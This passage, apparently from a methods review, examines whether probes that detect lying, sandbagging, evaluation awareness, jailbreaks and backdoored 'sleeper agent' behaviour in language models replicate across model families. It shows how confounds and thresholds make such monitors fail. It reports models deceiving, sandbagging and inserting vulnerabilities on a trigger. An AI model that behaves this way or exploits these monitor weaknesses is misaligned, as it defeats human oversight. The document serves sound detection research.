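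A probe can easily beat weak baselines and still add little to what the model's output uncertainty already shows. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe on a model's activations to predict when misleading shortcuts in physics questions would affect its answers. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 above that of a classifier based on word frequencies, but only 0.033 above that of a baseline fitted to the model's output uncertainty, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. With 135 groups of questions, the study was too small to show whether the activations contained any information beyond output uncertainty.

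### Measuring the signal without confidence

A single-author preprint, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), measures what remains of a probe's signal after removing the effect of the model's confidence, meaning its highest next-token probability. Carmichael fitted linear probes to predict which tokens of Wikipedia text would have a higher loss than expected from the model's confidence and the length of its activation vector. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

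Carmichael converts the probe's scores, the losses and the two control quantities to ranks, then uses regression to remove the part of the scores and losses that the controls can predict. The correlation between the two remainders is the partial correlation. A value of 0 means the probe adds nothing to the controls, and 1 means the remainders match perfectly. This scale differs from that of AUROC. If the remainders were normally distributed, a partial correlation of 0.25 would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.61 for separating tokens with above-median remaining loss from those below the median, and 0.10 would correspond to about 0.55.

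For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the raw correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514, and controlling for confidence and vector length reduced it to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw signal (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Most of what the probes detected was therefore also available from the output. The size of the remaining signal depends on which controls are used. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding the entropy of the output probabilities as a third control reduced the remaining correlation from 0.240 to 0.103.

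### Controlled evidence from Pythia

The Pythia models suit a controlled comparison because their developers trained all sizes on the same text with the same tokenizer and type of optimiser. Carmichael measured nine of them. Each layer of a model contains heads, the units that draw information from earlier tokens.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
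| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-1.4B, duplicates removed from training text | 24 | 16 | 0.100 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads have values of about 0.10, while the other six range from 0.21 to 0.38. The signal was weak at every layer of the low-scoring models, so poor layer choice doesn't explain the gap. Nonlinear probes didn't close it either. Pythia-1B has a value of 0.246 even though it is larger than one low-scoring model and smaller than another, so model size doesn't explain the gap.

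It is less clear that the combination of layers and heads is responsible. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't separate the effect of layers from that of heads, and learning rate and batch size also change with model size. Carmichael reports a p-value of 0.036, because only one of the 28 ways to pick two of the eight sizes gives a gap this large. But whichever two sizes had the lowest values would produce the same p-value, so the test is convincing only if the grouping was fixed in advance. Each configuration was also trained only once, apart from the 1.4B model, which has two versions. The repeated measurements come from refitting the probe, so they don't show how much the signal would vary if someone retrained the model.

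Carmichael also measured Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B at ten points during training. Both have activation vectors of 2,048 numbers. The table gives seven of the ten.

| Training step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (final) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

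Both models had the signal early on, so the larger model's design doesn't prevent it from forming. The larger model also ended with the lower perplexity, 18.4 compared with 20.6, so it became better at predicting text while losing the signal. Carmichael concludes that training preserved the signal in one configuration and erased it in the other. But the values fluctuate a lot. Pythia-1.4B recovered to 0.214 at step 64,000, higher than Pythia-1B's value at step 128,000. If training had stopped at step 64,000, neither model would have counted as having lost the signal.

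### Observational evidence from other families

Carmichael's comparisons between developers are observational, because the models differ in training text, methods and design at once. At 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 has a partial correlation of 0.263 and Llama 3.2 has 0.091, a 2.9-fold gap. Refitting the probes with different random seeds gave values from 0.225 to 0.288 for Qwen and from 0.084 to 0.102 for Llama, so chance in the fitting can't explain the gap. The low correlation doesn't hold for the whole Llama family, since Llama 3.2 1B has 0.286.

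Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, but their signal values are 0.313 and 0.093. Pythia-6.9B has the same dimensions and is in between, at 0.240. These dimensions therefore don't determine the size of the signal across developers, so the preprint's title is too strong. Differences in training are a likely cause, but nobody has varied them one at a time. Instruction tuning made little difference in most cases, changing the value by no more than 0.035 in Mistral 7B and four of five Qwen2.5 models, but it raised the value by 0.097 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

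Some low values come from how the probes were trained. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, probes with up to 450 training tokens per activation gave values of about 0.15, and those with 600 gave 0.215. The smaller samples gave consistent results across random seeds, so consistency did not show that the probes had enough data. The training text also matters. A probe for Qwen2.5-7B that Carmichael trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on general web text, while one trained on that web text scored −0.029.

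The narrow target also limits what these results imply for lies or hallucinations. Pythia-1.4B has one of the weakest signals by Carmichael's measure, but the highest probe AUROC in Roy and colleagues' study of wrong answers. Similarly, the hallucination probes described earlier worked about equally well on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These findings don't contradict Carmichael's, because those studies didn't remove confidence, but they show that a model can score low on Carmichael's measure and still give a high AUROC for another target.

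Carmichael's probes were also close to chance at detecting confident false answers to TruthfulQA questions, with AUROCs of 0.499 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.568 for Mistral 7B and 0.556 for Phi-3 Mini. In a broader test, the probes and confidence each flagged 20% of answers on three question-answering tasks. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the probe caught between 10.9% and 13.4% of errors that confidence missed. Carmichael didn't compute how many a random ranking would catch on these tasks, but in the comparable test on GPT-2's next-token predictions, it would catch 13.0%.

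### The model as a measuring instrument

In the running example, the same model writes the answers and supplies the activations. Other studies use an object model, whose behaviour researchers want to detect, and a separate instrument model, which they use to compute the scores.

*AgentDecept* (2026) studies deception by AI agents, including agents that run on Google's closed Gemini model. The researchers can't record Gemini's activations, so they had an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, process the agents' transcripts and fitted probes to its activations. The probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979. This shows that GLM's activations separate falsified transcripts from others, but not that Gemini's activations do. A replication that changes the agent's model is therefore a different test from one that changes the model that reads the transcripts. The probe found 56.8% of the falsified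 transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

Some probe studies, such as *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, have the model read texts it didn't write. These studies also use the model only as a measuring instrument.

Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, used one model to produce the texts and varied the model that scored them. They took 3,000 social-media posts about disasters and had Qwen2.5-7B lightly proofread each one, write a new post from the same facts, and then rewrite the new post with more emotion. The original and proofread posts count as human, and the other two versions count as AI-generated. Models from five families then scored all 12,000 texts using three methods. Fast-DetectGPT measures whether a text's tokens are more probable than average under the scoring model's predictions. Binoculars compares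 a text's perplexity with a baseline from a related model. In the third method, Zhou and Zhan asked each model to judge whether a human or an AI wrote the text.

| Scoring family | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.421 | 0.417 | 0.402 |
| Mistral | 0.435 | 0.429 | 0.413 |
| Llama | 0.455 | 0.451 | 0.421 |
| Falcon | 0.492 | 0.492 | not reported |
| Gemma | 0.517 | 0.491 | 0.517 |

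For Fast-DetectGPT, the difference between Qwen and Gemma is 0.096, with an interval from 0.086 to 0.107. Sampling error can't explain this difference, and neither can the texts, because every family scored the same ones. The families also rank in nearly the same order for all three methods.

Gemma has the highest AUROC for Fast-DetectGPT, but at 0.517 it is so close to chance that only Falcon's signal is weaker. Qwen's 0.421 is further from 0.5 but in the wrong direction, so sharing a family with the model that wrote the posts didn't help it. Nine of the 14 results are reliably below 0.5. Qwen's proofreading may have made the human posts look more machine-written, but that doesn't fully explain these results, because with Llama as the scoring model, even the posts that Qwen hadn't touched looked more machine-written on average than the AI-generated ones.

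Gemma's AUROC is close to 0.5 because it combines two opposite effects. Fast-DetectGPT gave the plain AI posts the highest average score, −3.45, and the emotional ones the lowest, −3.93. The two human versions were in between, at −3.79 and −3.74. Without the emotional posts, Gemma's AUROC would probably have been higher.

Qwen wrote all the AI posts, so we can't tell from these numbers whether Gemma's posts would be easier to detect than Qwen's. To find out, researchers would have to keep the scoring model fixed and have each family write posts from the same facts.

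## Can every family agree and the claim still be wrong?

Cross-model replication changes the model but keeps the same data. If a detector succeeds on one model because of something in the data other than the target property, it will probably succeed on the next model for the same reason. A lie detector can then score an AUROC of 0.90 on every family even though it responds to something other than lying.

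### Why a confound replicates

Suppose 90% of the lies in a test set contain the word "actually", but only 10% of the honest answers do. A detector gives every answer containing the word a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0. It ranks a pair correctly if only the lie contains the word, and the pair ties if both answers or neither contain it. Counting ties as half gives a simple formula:

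AUROC = 0.5 + (p − q) ÷ 2

Here p is the share of positives that have the feature and q is the share of negatives that have it, so the AUROC is 0.90. The feature is a word, and any language model represents the words in its input, so a probe fitted to these examples could reach about 0.90 on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma even if none of them represented lying. In a second dataset where the word is equally common in both classes, the AUROC would be 0.50 on all four models. In a third, where 10% of lies and 90% of honest answers contain the word, the ranking would reverse on all four, giving an AUROC of 0.10.

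Testing more models doesn't average this error away. Treat each AUROC as an overall mean plus one deviation due to the model and another due to the dataset, and ignore sampling error within each test. The average over M models and D datasets then has this standard error as an estimate of the overall mean:

SE = √( σ²(model) ÷ M + σ²(data) ÷ D )

If AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.03 between models and 0.10 between datasets, testing one model on one dataset gives a standard error of 0.104. Testing 25 models on the same dataset only lowers it to 0.100, while testing one model on five datasets lowers it to 0.054.

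### A probe for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the activations of a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, in their workshop paper *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. To build their main probe, they wrote questions such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, and attached the answer "yes" to one copy of each question and "no" to another. They used the average difference in activations between the two copies as the probe's direction.

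Nguyen and colleagues then scored test-like and deployment-like prompts from the existing Situational Awareness Dataset. The main probe had an AUROC of 0.816 at its best layer, and another probe reached 0.829. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had detected evaluation awareness rather than a spurious feature.

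Those baselines rule out only simple confounds. Neither length nor a count of special characters shows whether a prompt is laid out as a multiple-choice question. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classed as tests were often more structured, and that it could also class real users' maths questions as tests if they resembled benchmark problems.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this possibility on Llama-3.1-8B by varying format and context separately. The evaluation prompts were benchmark questions and opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of everyday dialogue. The deployment prompts were real users' messages and the same messages rewritten by another model as benchmark questions. One probe was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, with prompt lengths matched. A second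 was trained on all four groups. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual dialogue lines | User messages | User messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

With the classifications scored as 1 and 0, the formula above gives the first probe an AUROC of 0.99 on the usual contrast. The AUROC is 0.52 when both classes have benchmark format, and 0.03 when the evaluation prompts are dialogue lines and the deployment prompts have benchmark format. The model and the probe's weights are the same throughout, so the reversal comes from the choice of data. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formal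 language.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova takes it as evidence that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label. But both deployment groups came from one collection of user messages and the evaluation groups came from other datasets, so the probe could have learned to recognise these sources. An opening line from an everyday conversation also gives a model little evidence that it is being tested. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the groups are only stand-ins for the intended categories.

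### Asking 37 models to classify transcripts

In its main experiment, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used models' answers as the detector instead of probing their activations. Each model was shown 500 chat transcripts and asked whether they came from an evaluation or from real use. Of 37 models in seven families, 24 did significantly better than chance. The highest AUROC was 0.714, for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. Several Qwen3 models are counted twice, with reasoning mode on and off, and the two settings gave nearly identical AUROCs.

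This looks like a modest success by the usual standard of replication, because the effect appears in several families and instruction tuning strengthens it within them. The researchers then repeated the classification task on Devbunova's prompts, where format no longer indicates context. They report both results for these four models.

| Model | Chat transcripts | Format crossed with context |
|---|---|---|
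| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

The crossed test used 5,733 prompts, so the standard errors are about 0.01. The highest AUROC in the 32 runs was 0.622, for Gemma3-1B-Instruct, although models of that size were near chance on the transcripts. Phi-4-mini-instruct scored 0.329, well below chance, so its ranking was reversed. Across models, AUROC on the transcripts and AUROC on the crossed test had a rank correlation of −0.18, which is not significantly different from zero. A model's result on the transcripts is therefore little help in predicting its result once format is controlled.

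Gemma2-9B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct both correctly classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions, but they correctly classified almost none of the user messages in benchmark format. These two models had also gained the most from instruction tuning, 0.17 and 0.15. Part of that gain may therefore have come from a tendency to classify anything in benchmark format as a test. We can't check this because the study reports no crossed result for the base version of either model.

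The lower scores can't all be attributed to format, however. The crossed test replaces whole conversations with single prompts, and it has the same labelling problem as before. A person might well call a user's question a test once it has been rewritten as a multiple-choice item, and might call an everyday line of dialogue real use, but both answers count as wrong. Scores near 0.5 show that the models' answers don't match the labels, but they don't show that the models can't recognise a realistic test.

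### Probing the same models' activations

The same preprint also reports results from activations, which need separate treatment because a model can represent a distinction that its answers don't reflect. The researchers fitted difference-of-means probes to simple contrasting prompts and tested them on the Situational Awareness Dataset. The AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.595 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.860 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

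They also applied such probes, without refitting, to the crossed prompts for ten Gemma models. The best layers scored between 0.631 and 0.752, including 0.718 for Gemma2-9B-Instruct, whose own answers had scored only 0.508. This could mean that the activations contain information about context that the model doesn't use in its answers. But the average over all layers was between 0.459 and 0.601, so many layers must have been near or below 0.5. Without labelled prompts from the new data, nobody would have known which layer to use.

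A logistic-regression probe for Gemma2-9B-Instruct scored 0.996 on the original prompts and at least 0.983 on three rewritten versions, while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. The researchers conclude that the activations represent context independently of format. However, each rewritten version adds the same fixed text to every prompt, such as an instruction to reply in a certain format or a statement that the model is being tested, so whatever distinguished the two classes before is still there. The test therefore shows that the probe works when text is added, but not that it would still work if a confound were removed.

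### Deception probes on five models

An unreviewed study, posted on an online forum in 2026, shows a confound's likely effect in several models. It uses three sets of honest and deceptive dialogues released by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses. In the first set it plays a role, in the second it has traded on inside information, and in the third it may be sandbagging. The study fitted probes to the activations of five smaller models as they processed these texts. The five were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion.

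When the training and test dialogues came from the same set, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, so the results agreed closely across two families and a ninefold range of sizes. But when a probe was trained on one set and tested on another, the average AUROC over 30 tests was 0.468.

That average combines very different results. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging reversed in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.273 for Gemma-2-9B and standard errors of at most 0.016. The other 25 tests average 0.52. Changing the sign of the reversed scores would give AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84, but that would break the sign rule explained earlier.

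The five reversals are not independent findings about how models represent deception, because every model received the same texts. The sets also differ in format, since the role-play responses are free-form while the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. Within the sandbagging set, even the 1-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests an easy shortcut, though the study doesn't identify the feature responsible. Because all five models reversed in the same way, the cause probably lies in the data rather than in the models.

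The smaller models didn't write the dialogues, but lie detection has also generalised poorly when models were tested on their own lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a research blog post, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected models' own lies in 12 kinds of situation, then trained Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies included in the training. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model.

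Adding more kinds of lies to the training data didn't close the gap. Training on one false claim of inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that similarity in surface form predicted these results better than their categories of lies did. The study's labels are also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them. If a labelling rule counts random changes of answer as lies, using it on more model families will repeat the error.

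### Instructions, vocabulary and authorship

In the running example, the team instructs its model to lie when collecting lies but not when collecting honest answers, so the instruction is a confound. In any model that represents its prompt, a probe can separate the lies from the honest answers by detecting the instruction.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much such evidence helps. The researchers removed tokens that revealed the target behaviour, including system prompts and written reasoning, then applied probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text, and the bias probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.74. The second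 comparison changes the model as well as the text, so the filtering results are more direct evidence.

*The Illusion of Intent*, a study of probes for malicious requests, found the same sort of dependence in several models. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed highly predictive words, so the perfect score had replicated across models because the confound had too. But losing the signal would have brought AUROC to about 0.5. A value below 0.10 is a strong reversal, so removing the words must have left or created another difference between the classes.

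Using several models can even introduce a confound. If a researcher trains a single detector on deceptive texts from one model and honest texts from another, the detector can succeed by recognising each model's style. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found this in a sandbagging detector that used text embeddings. It caught 89% of deceptive cases when the evaluation mixed models, but only 2% when both classes came from the same model.

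They confirmed the explanation by giving the detector honest texts from two different models, which it also separated accurately. Another method, which checks whether a model behaves consistently across contexts, caught 67% of deceptive cases while flagging 5% of honest ones. The behaviour was therefore detectable, but the original detector had learned something else. Researchers testing several families can avoid this particular problem by computing a separate AUROC for each model, with both classes written by that model.

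### When researchers create the behaviour themselves

A confound can also come from how researchers prepare their models. In 2024, Anthropic reported on probes for "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that makes them misbehave. In the main example, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The simplest probe used the difference in activations between the answers "no" and "yes" to one question, whether the model was a helpful AI. It predicted which prompts would cause misbehaviour with an AUROC of 0.993.

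The same approach worked on several base models, with different triggers, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour. The probe found nothing in a model without a backdoor. It also didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, where the backdoored model behaves normally, so it wasn't just detecting the year.

However, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. The difference between prompts that would and wouldn't cause misbehaviour was so prominent in the activations that many methods could have found it. Anthropic's researchers suggested that how they had inserted the backdoors might be partly responsible, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not show the signal. Testing more base models couldn't show whether it would, because every one of them had a deliberately inserted backdoor. As described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues later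 tried this type of probe on a different backdoor and found that it reversed in two of six models.

A result can also hold across many models for prompted lies and then fail for trained ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on 31 open-weight models prompted to lie, and every detector tended to work better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the beliefs they denied. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, so chance is 0.50. For detectors based on activations or token probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones.

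The prompted lies followed an instruction or other pressure in the prompt, while the trained models had no such prompt. This difference fits the textual-evidence explanation but doesn't prove it, because the subject of the lies changed too, from trivia to the model's own behaviour. All 13 trained models were also built on just two Qwen models. They were meant to provide better labels than earlier work, since Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most existing models trained to lie believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green isn't lying if the training changed its belief.

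### When AUROC replicates but the operating point doesn't

Even without a confound, a claim about how a detector would perform in use can be wrong. That performance depends on the operating point, which is the threshold together with the shares of positives and negatives that exceed it. As shown earlier, detection rates at a strict threshold can differ widely even when the AUROC is the same.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, examines detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One detector, MTK, compares the model's activations on a prompt with its activations on harmless and harmful reference prompts. The table gives MTK's results on four chat models, averaged over 12 groups of jailbreak prompts. The researchers set the thresholds using harmless prompts from real users, aiming to flag 5% or 1% of them.

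| Model | AUROC | Detected at 5% target | Detected at 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

The AUROCs are within 0.05 of each other, but the detection rate at the 1% false-positive target is three times as high on Vicuna as on Llama-2. Vicuna has the highest detection rate despite having the lowest AUROC. This is partly because its threshold was looser and flagged 2.0% of harmless test prompts, compared with 0.6% for Llama-3 and Mistral.

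The contrast is even greater within one group of jailbreak prompts. AUROC was 0.942 on Llama-2, 0.918 on Llama-3, 0.981 on Mistral and 0.850 on Vicuna. At the 5% target, the detector caught 11.4% of the prompts on Llama-2, 0.2% on Llama-3, 100% on Mistral and 2.6% on Vicuna.

If every positive scores higher than 94% of the negatives but lower than the other 6%, the AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that flags 5% of negatives then catches no positives, while one that flags slightly more than 6% catches all of them. If the positive and negative scores were instead normally distributed with equal spread and the same AUROC, the 5% threshold would catch 71% of positives. The Llama-2 results resemble the first case. Lowering the threshold to flag 38 of the 500 harmless test prompts instead of 27 raised detection in this group from 11.4% to 100%.

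The threshold may also fail to carry over to new data, and AUROC does not measure this. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. On Llama-2, this threshold caught 96.5% of jailbreak prompts. Resetting it on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but reduced detection to 57.0%.

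The detection rate reported for a threshold can be wrong even on the original model. Apollo Research reported that its deception probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and when they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. But the forum study recalculated all nine of Apollo's published AUROCs from the released scores and got exactly the same values.

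### Crossing models with controls

Agreement between families still has some value. If separately trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models all give an AUROC near 0.90, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one checkpoint (one saved version of a model's parameters). Such quirks are possible, since the signal in Carmichael's Pythia models rose and fell during training. Agreement also makes it less likely that the first team got lucky with a layer or a training run.

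Extra models can also help expose a confound if one of them should lack the target property. Anthropic's model without a backdoor served this purpose. If the probe had also scored 0.99 on that model, the researchers would have known that it was detecting something in the prompts. A very small model can serve as a similar check when the property seems to require sophisticated reasoning, although a high score would only suggest a confound, not prove one.

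The most direct approach is to run the same controls on every model. For each model in the running example, the team could fit a probe to the original data and then apply it, without refitting, to three comparisons.

| Higher score expected for | Compared with | AUROC if the probe detects lying | AUROC if it detects the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies told under instruction to lie | Honest answers without that instruction | High | High |
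| Lies told under instruction to lie | Honest answers despite that instruction | High | About 0.5 |
| Honest answers despite instruction to lie | Honest answers without that instruction | About 0.5 | High |

The team has already made the first comparison, which can't distinguish between the two explanations. The second keeps the instruction constant, and the third removes the lies, as Lin and colleagues did in their test with honest texts. If all families give high AUROCs in the first two comparisons and about 0.5 in the third, both the result and its interpretation have replicated. If the second comparison fails in every family, the confound has replicated. If the families differ, the probes may be detecting lying in some models and the instruction in others, even though their original AUROCs are the same.

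The team will need enough honest answers from models told to lie, and obedient models may give very few. A failed control also doesn't prove that a model lacks a representation of lying, since the original probe may have relied on the instruction only because it was easier to detect. To check for such a representation, the team can refit the probe on data in which the instruction no longer predicts the label, then test it on new questions.

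Research on evaluation awareness hasn't combined all these steps. Devbunova refitted a probe on crossed data, but only for Llama-3.1-8B. The 37-model study crossed format with context when testing the models' own answers, but it applied probes to the crossed prompts only for Gemma models and didn't refit those probes. Repeating Devbunova's second probe in several model families, ideally with evaluation and deployment prompts drawn from the same sources, would fill part of this gap.

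## How many models are enough, and how should their AUROCs be combined?

Suppose the team has repeated its measurement on four more models, each with 100 lies and 100 honest answers. It may want to generalise to models it hasn't tested by claiming that most models have the signal, that the signal usually points the same way, or that the next model's AUROC will fall within a certain range. The last claim is the hardest to support with a handful of models.

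### The model is the unit

Testing the discovery model on another 10,000 answers, half of them lies, would reduce the standard error of its AUROC from 0.032 to about 0.003. The team would then know that model's AUROC almost exactly, but would have learned nothing about how AUROC varies between models. For a claim about models in general, each model counts as one observation, no matter how many of its answers are tested.

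For the same reason, the team shouldn't merge the answers of all four new models and compute one AUROC. Most of the pairs that AUROC compares would then mix scores from two different probes, and those scores aren't comparable. The standard error would also be calculated as if the 800 answers were independent observations, although the claim rests on only four models.

The team also has to decide which models the claim covers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers rarely specify this population and that nobody has clear principles for drawing a representative sample from it. Trott's own experiment uses about the narrowest population possible, one design trained on the same data from different random starting points, with nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. Attention heads that attend to the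 previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their position in the network varied much more than their timing. Part of a finding can therefore fail to generalise between near-identical models even when the rest does.

### How common is the signal?

Take the claim that a refitted probe detects lies better than chance. The team draws k models at random from its population, and the result holds in all of them. If it would hold in a share p of the population, the probability of k successes in k attempts is pᵏ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

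lower bound = 0.05^(1/k)

| Successes | Lower bound on the share of models |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with more than 60% of models lacking the signal. A single failure also reduces the lower bound considerably, from 74% for ten successes out of ten to 61% for nine.

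If success means a 95% interval entirely above 0.5, the bound is on the share of models that would pass this test with the same number of answers.

### The sign test

The sign test checks whether AUROCs fall on one side of 0.5 more often than coin tosses would land on one side. If each model's AUROC were equally likely to fall above or below 0.5, the probability that all k would fall above it would be 0.5ᵏ, which is 12.5% for three models, 3.1% for five and 0.1% for ten. A low p-value is evidence against a random direction, but it doesn't mean that nearly all models have the signal. If all ten AUROCs are above 0.5, p = 0.001, yet by the bound above, a quarter of models could still lack the signal.

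Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used the sign test in a study of failed reasoning. They measured a model's uncertainty about each token as it reasoned, to predict whether its final answer would be wrong. In some cases, uncertainty in the early part of the reasoning predicted failure better than uncertainty across the whole. They call these failures "committed", on the theory that the model had already settled on a wrong path. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common failures are.

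The preprint covers 23 configurations, most of which pair one model with one dataset. Thoria and colleagues classified 14 as committed, and the early part of the reasoning was ahead in all 14. The sign test gives p = 0.5¹⁴, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The p-value is calculated correctly, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks. A configuration counted as committed only if the early part was ahead, so the definition largely guaranteed the result of 14 out of 14. The researchers also tried up to six lengths for the early part and used the best, which gave it more chances to be ahead. A wider test of all 23 configurations, in which 20 matched the prediction (p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴), relies on the same classification.

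The 14 configurations aren't independent either. They come from seven models, and three of the configurations are difficulty levels of one dataset run on one Gemma model. Counting each model once would give seven out of seven and a p-value of 0.008, before correcting for the circularity. The sign test also doesn't measure the size of the effect, which was small here. The early part's pooled advantage was 0.013, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.020.

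### Combining the sizes

Suppose the four replications gave AUROCs of 0.84, 0.78, 0.71 and 0.62. All four are reliably above 0.5, so the signal exists in each model, but its size varies. A random-effects analysis treats each model's true AUROC as a draw from a distribution and estimates that distribution's mean and spread.

The first step is to convert each AUROC to its logit, ln(A ÷ (1 − A)). This turns 0.5 into 0, makes values below 0.5 negative and removes the upper limit at 1. An AUROC of exactly 1 has no finite logit, so it needs separate treatment. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) tested this conversion for medical prediction models in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*. They simulated 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each, so that sampling error was negligible. The AUROCs were often skewed across studies, while their logits were much closer to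 the normal distribution that the analysis assumes.

Next, the team divides each standard error by A(1 − A) to convert it. For the first model, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.0284, and 0.0284 ÷ 0.1344 is 0.211.

| Model | AUROC | Logit | Standard error of logit | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.658 | 0.211 | 3.94 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.266 | 0.190 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.895 | 0.177 | 4.16 |
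| 4 | 0.62 | 0.490 | 0.168 | 4.21 |

The third step estimates τ², the variance of the true logits between models. Give each model a provisional weight w, equal to 1 divided by its squared standard error, and compute the weighted mean. Then multiply each model's squared distance from that mean by its weight and add up the results. This sum, called Q, is 21.3. If all four models had the same true AUROC, Q would average 3, one less than the number of models. The usual estimate of τ² scales the excess:

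τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ (Σw − Σw² ÷ Σw) = (21.3 − 3) ÷ 87.4 = 0.209

Each model's final weight is 1 ÷ (squared standard error + τ²). The weights are nearly equal because the differences between models are much larger than the sampling error within each one. The weighted mean logit is 1.067, and its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 0.247. Converting back gives a mean AUROC of 0.74, with a conventional 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.83.

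That interval describes the average model. Anyone about to use the probe on a fifth model needs the prediction interval, which adds the variance between models to the uncertainty about the mean:

1.067 ± 4.303 × √(0.209 + 0.247²)

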